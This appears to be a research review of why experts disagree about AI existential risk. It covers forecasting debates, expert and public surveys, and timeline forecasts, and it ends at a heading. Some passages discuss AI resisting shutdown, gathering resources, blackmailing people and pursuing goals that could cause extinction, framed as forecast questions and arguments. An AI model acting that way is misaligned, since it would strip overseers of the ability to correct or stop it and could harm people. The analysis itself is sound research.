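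Concerned participants disagreed about whether a "yes" would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would be reassuring because it would show that evaluators could catch the behaviour in time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post also raised a problem with the wording: meeting one version of the criteria would take the equivalent of a team of human engineers for frontier models built for specialised hardware. Still, the question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, compared with seven for the runner-up.

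For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the tournament superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction risk had risen to 5% or more. The second was whether a panel of top superforecasters would be at least 90% confident that a technology capable of killing everyone will exist by 2100, and the third was whether an AI had swung a democratic election on its own initiative. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. The second was whether major powers had gone to war, and the third was what METR had found about dangerous abilities.

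Some often debated questions had no value for the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

A single question could matter more to an individual than these group medians suggest. At least half of the concerned group had a question that was about 5% as valuable as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, and at least half of the sceptics had one that was nearly 10% as valuable. But these questions often differed from person to person.

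The finer rankings are not very reliable. When FRI repeatedly redrew groups of 11 from its own participants, the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise, although the ranking of the question about superforecasters changing their minds was fairly stable. Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. One question described two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said these would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. In an hour-long forecast on the same events, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

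So most of the disagreement would probably remain in 2030. That could be because the participants missed the best questions, because several surprises together would reduce the disagreement more than any single one, or because the events that matter most to both sides are much further in the future.

### Agreement about the longer run

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas.

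The two groups disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with an advantage over people at least as large as the one people held over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Not everyone thought displacement would be bad, so these dates aren't forecasts of catastrophe.

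FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included the loss of half the world's population, a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10, and human extinction caused by AI, whether through misuse, by accident or because an AI intended it.

| When at least one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
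| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The last row means that the groups put the total risk at 40% and 30%. These totals are close, even though the groups differed more than a hundredfold about existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group expected any bad outcome to come this century, while the sceptics spread the risk across the millennium.

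This suggests that much of the dispute is about when AI becomes dangerous, but the two groups agree less than they appear to. At least three quarters of the concerned group gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding all these outcomes than the median sceptic did. The wider set also combines extinction with outcomes that sceptics consider much more likely. For example, sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a severe fall in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% in the concerned group. Also, nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

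### The four long-term drivers

Rosenberg and colleagues name four differences in expectations as key drivers of the disagreement: how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. They don't rank the four. Their longer discussion of long-term disagreement covers only the first two, which may reflect emphasis but doesn't measure how much each difference contributes.

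Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but their dates for human displacement were 405 years apart because they disagreed about how quickly AI would advance and spread. The sceptics thought that humans would remain necessary for a long tail of important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that progress in robotics would lag behind progress in thinking. They also expected firms and governments to adopt new technology slowly. The concerned group thought human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI wouldn't need robots because it could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

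This disagreement about timing is partly about institutions. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of cost, coordinated human decisions or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%. If someone expects AI to take over late because they expect people to hold it back, a survey that records only the date will make timelines appear responsible for an effect that is partly due to beliefs about institutional adaptation.

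The sceptics agreed that a dangerous AI was possible but saw no good reason to think dangerous goals more likely than others. They argued that an AI might be indifferent to people, and that deception and violence are inefficient ways to get things done. Blake pointed out that humans don't set out to exterminate every cockroach. Members of the concerned group replied that an AI pursuing almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and prevent interference (instrumental convergence), and might kill people as a side effect. They also worried that training could produce a system that behaves well in familiar situations but pursues other goals in new ones.

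Some of the best evidence that goals matter comes from separate forecasts for different routes to extinction by 2100. The median forecasts in the concerned and sceptical groups were 12% and 0.02% for an AI that causes extinction intentionally (a 600-fold difference), 3% and 0.01% for an AI that does so unintentionally (300-fold), and 0.5% and 0.03% for humans who use AI to cause extinction (about 17-fold). The much narrower gap for misuse suggests that a good deal of the dispute is about what AI systems would do on their own. Killing everyone has to be physically possible in all three cases, so if the groups disagreed mainly about how hard that is, the three gaps should be about equally wide. Timelines could also explain some of the contrast, since an AI acting alone might need far greater abilities than one that people are helping.

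The difficulty of killing everyone still matters to the disagreement. FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, which many people would survive. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with more than 160-fold for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. The sceptics found mass death much more plausible than extinction, though the groups remained far apart on both. In percentage points, the gap was larger for mass death (31 points) than for existential catastrophe (20 points).

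The evidence about society's response is harder to interpret. Several sceptics expected people to see the danger coming and act, and Blake's main disagreement with the concerned group was that it underestimated humanity's instinct for self-preservation. No concerned participant named policy responses as their main disagreement with the sceptics. But the forecasts don't consistently show that sceptics expected more regulation. Sceptics gave a 10% chance that by 2030 the US would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the concerned group gave 80%.

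The forecasts on two questions about a list of 12 policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy are even stranger. Given ten minutes to forecast whether at least four of the ideas would be in force by 2030, the concerned group gave a median of 65% and the sceptics 15%. Given an hour to forecast whether the US federal government would implement at least five, the concerned group gave a median of 36% and the sceptics 50%. The second condition is harder to meet, yet the sceptics' median more than tripled, and they went from expecting less government action than the concerned group to expecting more.

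The near-term cruxes also allow a rough comparison of the drivers. Rosenberg and colleagues link the AI-writing and robotics questions below to timelines, and the dangerous-abilities, shutdown and alignment questions to goals. The other questions are matched to drivers by subject. The last column gives the predicted change in disagreement for the median pair on FRI's logarithmic measure, so a minus sign means the pair would end up closer together.

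| Driver | Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | A robot run by AI assembles a complex model car | 20% | 5% | −2.8% |
| Timelines | An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | −1.6% |
| Timelines | World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | +5.3% |
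| Goals | Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
| Goals | Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | −2.0% |
| Goals | Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | +2.0% |
| Difficulty of killing everyone | Superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
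| Society's response | A US–China body promotes AI safety standards | 25% | 15% | +0.9% |
| Society's response | An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 5% | 3% | +1.5% |

On the question about economic growth, every concerned participant gave growth above 15% a higher probability than any sceptic did. If the groups disagreed only about timelines, this question should have been an excellent crux. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Across both groups, ten people thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw rapid growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others saw it as a sign that people had managed to control AI. Learning the answer would therefore be expected to drive the groups further apart.

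A question about goals has the largest convergent effect in the table, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't call that a ranking, and I wouldn't either.

The evaluators' question is about what models can do, and a model could be able to avoid shutdown without having any aim that would lead it to try. A "yes" would also be evidence about the pace of progress. We can conclude at most that these 22 people considered evidence about dangerous behaviour more useful than evidence about growth or regulation.

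### Differences in worldview

The fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that elaborate theories about it usually fail. The concerned group put more weight on arguments with several theoretical steps. They also started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

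Teshi, a concerned participant, described the contrast as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%, but if survival requires five independent things to go right, with the same odds, the risk is about 97%. The estimate therefore depends on which outcome a person treats as the default.

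Rosenberg and colleagues also point to differences in whom each group trusted. If the five alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. This question was the most likely to widen the disagreement, by about 10% for the median pair. If superforecasters changed their minds, the concerned group would learn something from it, but less than the sceptics would.

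That comparison isn't quite fair to the sceptics. The question about alignment researchers is whether they will become less worried, which would move them towards what sceptics already believe, whereas the one about superforecasters is whether they will become more worried, which would surprise the sceptics. A question about alignment researchers doubling their estimates might have produced a different result, although one sceptic said these researchers' reasoning was too unlike their own to be very persuasive.

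Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post disputed the worldview finding. One argued that the concerned group's taste for theoretical arguments can't be called a difference in worldview without knowing whether they reason this way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, it might be special pleading. Another thought the pattern came from the structure of the debate, because a sceptic can point out that AI has never caused extinction, while anyone who expects a break with the past needs a theory to explain why. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records.

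The first objection is strong because the debate covered only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues say a detailed analysis of worldviews was beyond the project's scope, and they list as an open question whether the difference would persist in other debates.

### Who took part

With 11 people in each group, one or two different recruits could have changed many of the medians. How FRI chose them matters just as much. In the tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's. In the debate, the concerned group's starting median for existential catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics'. The questions differ slightly, but most of that increase must come from FRI's decision to recruit people who disagreed strongly. That decision was sensible for studying a disagreement, but it makes the debate a poor source for estimating how beliefs and risk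 estimates are related among AI researchers or the public.

The way participants were chosen also made persuasion less likely. All the sceptics had already been through a tournament in which others had an incentive to persuade them, and they qualified for the debate by having given a low estimate. FRI had in effect selected people whom the arguments had already failed to persuade. The concerned participants were there because someone had recommended them as good advocates for their view.

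Most of those recommendations came through Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. Worried researchers outside that network might care more about misuse or weak institutions, for example, and less about instrumental convergence. The prominence of AI goals among the drivers could therefore partly reflect how participants were selected.

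Forecasts varied within both groups. One concerned participant's forecast fell from 4% to 2.4%, and one sceptic's fell from 3% to 2%. Their forecasts were closer to each other than to those of most members of their own groups.

### Policy as something to forecast

None of the 37 crux questions was about whether participants supported a policy. Policies appeared only as possible events, such as an international pause or required testing. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 9% if countries enforced a pause of at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if they didn't. The sceptics' estimates were 0.09% and 0.10%. These estimates don't measure whether participants wanted a pause.

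These policy forecasts may not predict people's own reactions. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them cited policy responses when they lowered those estimates.

The sceptics' comments came closest to stating support for policy. One wrote that a 1% risk was high. Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

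## Beliefs about whether AI will have goals of its own

The two groups in FRI's debate differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, but FRI had picked those 22 people because they disagreed. Severin Field (2025) looked for divisions in a larger sample, surveying 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field concluded that experts hold one of two views, "AI as controllable tool" or "AI as uncontrollable agent". But in Field's data, beliefs about AI goals mostly separate worried experts from unworried ones less well than other beliefs do, which we wouldn't expect if experts were divided that way.

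### Two clusters of belief among experts

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimated the response rate at 10%. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and the safety researchers at ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

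Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 of the interviews that the researcher Vael Gates held with AI experts in 2022, and based the statements on those objections. Two statements are directly about goals. Among participants, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

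People who expected AIs to be tools also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

These clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field drew them from a network that links two answers if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25, a level at which one answer explains only about 6% of the variance in the other. The network also left out statements with weaker correlations, which makes the pattern look tidier. Many people fit neither cluster. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

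### Whether goals are the dividing line

Field gives average answers by profession, so we can check on which statements safety researchers and academics differ. We divide each difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of all the answers to put the statements on the same scale. For the statement about tools, this gives (3.09 − 2.57) / 1.07 = 0.49.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
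|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
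| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| **Future AIs will be tools without their own goals** | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| **Self-preservation drives will emerge** | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 1.03 | 0.35 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 0.13 |

The two statements about goals rank seventh and eighth out of nine. Safety researchers only leaned towards expecting AIs to have goals, and academics expected self-preservation drives almost as much as safety researchers did. The professions disagreed much more about whether AGI is close enough to worry about and whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI.

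The off-switch question is partly about goals, since an AI that wants to keep running has a reason to stop people from turning it off. But academics expected such drives nearly as often, so beliefs about goals alone can't explain why they trusted the off switch so much more. They may also have different beliefs about control and capability, such as that engineers would notice the problem in time or that an AI would be too weak to resist.

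The wording may also have hidden some disagreement about goals. "Future AIs will be tools" could mean all of them or most of them, and a safety researcher who expects both tools and agents might reasonably have chosen the middle of the scale.

The larger problem is that probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, since every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh. Field says safety researchers make up 9.3% of the sample, but no whole number of people is 9.3% of 111. The percentages for all four professional groups do fit a total of 86, with 57 academics, 14 people from industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. If one of the seven safety researchers who probably rated the statements had answered two points higher on the tools statement, the gap with academics would have shrunk from 0.49 to 0.22.

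One group has only seven people and the other about 57, so the margin of error on each gap is roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The gaps on goals could therefore be zero, but the gap on the off switch almost certainly isn't. We still can't be sure that the two professions disagree more about the off switch than about goals. The gaps on the off switch and on tools differ by 0.75, which would be statistically significant only if people's answers to the two statements were correlated above about 0.5.

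The comparison between industry and safety researchers is also less clear-cut. People in industry agreed more strongly than academics that AIs will be tools, with a mean of 3.50. Their gap with safety researchers on that statement is therefore 0.87, slightly larger than the 0.82 gap on whether AGI is too far away. The gap on self-preservation drives is only 0.34.

None of these differences are in policy support, so the table can't show whether an academic who expects AI to have goals of its own is more likely to support a licensing law than one who doesn't. People often go into safety research because they already think AI is dangerous, so the table may show which beliefs lead to that career.

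### When experts think AGI should be built

The survey's nearest measure of policy support is a question about when we should build AGI. Participants chose between never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and developing more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry participants' answers varied more, and about 36% of them (five people, if the group had 14) preferred rapid development.

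People's preferred date for AGI was related to their beliefs about control. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. The gap was 1.2 standard deviations, about the same as the one between academics and safety researchers. Field also reports a similar pattern for the other technical beliefs, which include both statements about goals. The preferred date was also strongly related to how serious people thought the risk was.

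This is better evidence than a comparison of professions, because it relates each person's belief to their own preference. But the question doesn't mention a law, a treaty or anyone who would enforce a delay, so someone could choose "not soon" and still oppose a government pause. The figures for each answer also aren't adjusted for the other beliefs, so beliefs about control or timing could explain part of any relationship between beliefs about AI's goals and this preference.

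### Whether doubters have heard the arguments

Another explanation for the disagreement, from Field, is that sceptics don't know the safety literature. Field tested this partly by asking participants how familiar they were with instrumental convergence, an idea the concerned group had relied on in FRI's debate. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% "had heard of" it, but the body gives 21% as the share who knew the idea fairly well or well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so at least 37% must have heard of it.

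Experts who knew the idea better were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. If 86 people answered, that 29% is about five people out of 17, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 17 probably included most of the safety researchers, so familiarity with the idea may partly reflect profession.

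Field also tested whether reading about the risks would change people's minds. The survey randomly assigned each participant one of four texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, on the fear that AI won't do what people want
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is largely about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article on AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction, as a baseline

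Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to establish an effect, and results were similar across the texts. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing.

The experiment was too small to support Field's inference that experts' worldviews are robust. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for less than five minutes of reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest effect. The texts also covered much more than goals, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown which belief had changed.

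Gates's interviews with 97 machine learning researchers give a reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains much. The interviews took place in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 92 of the researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who had were slightly more likely to accept the argument that misaligned AI is dangerous, but 30 of the 55 people who accepted it had never heard of alignment before.

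A long conversation may still do more than a short text. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% of the participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. The follow-up had no comparison group, though, and participants may have wanted to please the interviewer.

### What experts object to in the argument about goals

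AI Impacts has surveyed far more researchers about alignment, but Gates's interviews show how researchers reasoned when they heard the arguments in person. Gates asked about two arguments. The first is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, about instrumental goals, is that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is also dangerous.

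| | Accepted it at some point | Never accepted it | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment argument | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| Instrumental-goals argument | 55 | 36 | 6 |

Of those who responded, 58% accepted the alignment argument and 60% accepted the instrumental goals argument. These figures overstate acceptance because the analysis counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point, even if they later rejected it. Fifty-eight people rejected the alignment argument at some point, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it. That leaves at most 37 people, or 39%, who accepted it and never rejected it. For the instrumental goals argument, the maximum is 40 people, or 44%. One person also did most of the sorting into categories, and nobody systematically checked it.

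The objections are more informative than the totals. People who rejected the argument about instrumental goals mostly said that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that led to such behaviour, or that humans or other AIs would supervise it. Objections to the alignment argument included that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that testing would catch failures before release, and that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Most of these objections are about what engineers and companies will do. Someone who holds them could believe that badly designed AI would pursue dangerous goals but not worry, because they expect people to design it well or catch the problem. Researchers can't distinguish this person from someone who thinks AI goals are impossible if they ask only whether AI "will have its own goals".

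Accepting the alignment argument also barely predicted whether people wanted to act on it. Fifty people answered both the question about the argument and one about working on long-term AI safety. Of those who accepted the argument, 32% were working on it or interested in doing so, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Gates often skipped the second question with people who had rejected the arguments, so the sceptics who answered it may have been unusually sympathetic. Declining to change careers is also very different from opposing a law. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who share a belief about AI goals will agree on what to do.

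### Design or emergence

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, gives AI goals a more central role in the dispute. They used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that often feature AI researchers and executives. The analysis covered nearly 500 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

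The models then grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story. The most common pessimistic story, from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. One optimistic story was that AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to do harm, because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution. Koçak and her colleagues summarise the debate as design versus emergence. One side sees AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while the other sees it as a process whose abilities and failures nobody can fully foresee.

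That question is broader than whether AI will have goals, because a system without goals could still fail in ways nobody foresaw. The counts also suggest that the two sides often argue about different things. Pessimists most often discussed what AI would want. Optimists more often argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, a claim that ten arguments relied on, while the optimistic story about AI's drives appeared in six.

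In the study's main example, Yann LeCun, a well-known optimist, thinks that gradual development and countermeasures will keep catastrophic risks manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks that superintelligence can't be controlled permanently. The models traced their disagreement to three questions: whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world with many good AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the historical pattern of countering new threats as they arise applies to irreversible failures. None of these questions is about whether AI will have goals. Four other disagreements followed from the first question, which is about timing.

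The method has weaknesses. Koçak and her colleagues matched the two sides' stories by hand, using their own understanding of the debate, so "design versus emergence" is partly their interpretation. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models filled in. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't check the later steps of comparing speakers and grouping their stories.

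The guests are also people one host chose to interview, and what they say in public may differ from what convinced them. The study didn't measure support for any policy.

### Having goals and being conscious

Survey researchers often ask the public whether AI has a mind, which can mean that it has goals or that it is conscious (sentient), able to have experiences such as pain. A system could have goals without being conscious, or the reverse. Goals would be a reason to control AI, while consciousness would be a reason to protect it or not to create it.

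People seem to distinguish between agency and experience in AI systems. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) discusses earlier research in which people attributed more agency than experience to these systems.

In one of those studies, people judged a social robot to have more agency than a young chimpanzee but about as much capacity for experience as a dead person.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey found a similar distinction. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 US adults to what extent large language models had each of 14 capacities. They then used factor analysis to group capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. Seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals formed one group. Having feelings and experiencing emotions formed another, and most of the rest, such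 as being rational or friendly, formed a third.

Beliefs about whether an AI is autonomous and whether it is sentient influence each other. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI to participants as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient made people see it as more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of calling it autonomous on how sentient it seemed. A survey that asks only about consciousness will therefore partly measure beliefs about goals.

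In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 59% of the public and 46% of AI researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. The two groups differed more on policy. Immediate regulation had the support of 66% of the public, compared with 41% of researchers. More researchers (66%) than members of the public (41%) opposed an outright ban, which 31% of the public supported.

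Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI depends heavily on the survey. About 70% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported one, compared with 43% of the public in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, excluding those who neither agreed nor disagreed.

### Perceived minds and support for bans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known regression on AIMS data. It uses perceived risk, trust and demographics, but not beliefs about AI goals, to predict support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced AI. With the other factors held constant, a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. Believing that AI will have its own goals could affect policy support by raising perceived risk, but this regression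 doesn't test that.

The measure of support for bans also combines questions about AI minds and AI capability. It averages support for bans on AGI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on sentient AI. People tended to answer all three alike, with average support for each ban between 4.6 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale. They may worry about minds and capability equally, or they may dislike advanced AI in general and not have distinguished much between the bans.

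In the AIMS survey, people who attributed more mind to language models saw less risk in AI and were less supportive of bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which is the opposite of what the usual account predicts. But Pauketat and colleagues measured perceived mind by averaging ratings of all 14 capacities. Only three of these are about self-direction, while others include friendliness, upholding human values and keeping goals that are safe for humans, so someone who thinks well of chatbots would score high. The questions were also about current language models, and a person can think today's chatbots have no goals but expect future systems to have them.

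A better test is possible with the same public data. The people who rated whether language models decide their own goals also answered the questions about slowdowns and bans, so a researcher could use just the three self-direction answers to predict policy support, holding beliefs about feelings constant.

Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of autonomy. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as autonomous made people see AI as more threatening, more so than describing it as sentient. Describing the AI as autonomous had no effect on people's policy preferences, and describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects.

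Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, in *Suspicious of AI?*, also found that perceived autonomy predicted how threatening people found AI, as well as how far they believed conspiracy theories about it. In a US survey experiment, *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, full autonomy reduced support for an AI technology (a coefficient of −0.13), though 99% accuracy raised it by three times as much (0.39). But people who are less supportive of a technology may not want the government to restrict it. The closest evidence of an effect on policy support comes from an earlier study that Pauketat and colleagues cite, in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research.

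The four experiments found no effect on policy support, but they could have missed a small one. If calling an AI autonomous raises perceived threat by 0.2 standard deviations, and Bullock and colleagues' coefficient of 0.49 is entirely causal, support for a slowdown would rise by about 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment of the average size among these four, with about 675 people split evenly into two groups, would miss an effect that small roughly three times out of four. An analysis pooling all four would still miss it more than a quarter of the time.

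The descriptions also covered only one AI, while the policy questions were about AI in general. A participant could accept that this system governs itself without concluding that most future systems will, or that the government should slow AI development.

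## Beliefs about how soon advanced AI will arrive

In Field's survey, safety researchers and academics differed about twice as much over the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about as over the statement that AIs will be tools. This makes beliefs about timelines look more important than beliefs about AIs' goals, but the statement about timelines is vague. An academic who agrees with it could mean that AGI is 15 years away or 100, and could be thinking of the first working system in a laboratory or of the time when most people notice a difference at work.

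### Three dates that people call a timeline

A timeline can be the date when AI matches people, the date when it far exceeds them, or the date when its effects reach the economy. Suppose two researchers both expect AI to match people at every task in 2040. One thinks this AI will quickly design better successors, far exceed people by 2042 and do most paid work by 2050. The other thinks further progress will need slow experiments in the physical world and firms will adopt AI cautiously, so AI will not far exceed people until 2070 or do most paid work until 2090. Their answers to a survey question about when AI will match people would not reveal this disagreement. The two groups in FRI's debate disagreed in this way. Both thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, but they expected it to displace humans at very different times.

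People can also agree on when mass automation will happen but disagree on when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and slow adoption might give the same date for mass automation as someone who expects AGI in 2060 and fast adoption. They might support the same unemployment policies, but only the first has an urgent reason to worry about what an AGI system could do inside the company that built it.

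### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

The longest series of timeline forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts paid the participants and, to keep the survey short, put many of the questions to only a random subset of them.

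Survey respondents answered two questions about the first kind of timeline. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about full automation of labour, which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

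| Wave | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are so far apart, given that an occupation is a collection of tasks. Before asking about full automation, the surveys asked about four particular jobs, such as surgeon, and asked respondents to think of one of the last jobs that machines could take over. These questions may have brought harder cases to mind. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, in which case the later date partly reflects how fast they think institutions change.

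Smaller differences in wording also affect forecasts. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and their answers put it 17 years away. The others gave its probability by certain years, and their answers put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the widely reported 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves. That shift still seems real, because AI Impacts used both wordings each time. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions on tasks and occupations and reporting a range. In that analysis, researchers give full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

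Respondents thought far-superhuman AI could arrive long after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after 30 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 10% figure senseless, because a machine that does everything better than people, and is designed completely differently, would already be far better at most things. His point about the definition is fair, but the answers still show that many researchers don't expect far-superhuman AI to follow soon after HLMI, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that it will.

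### The wave published in September 2026

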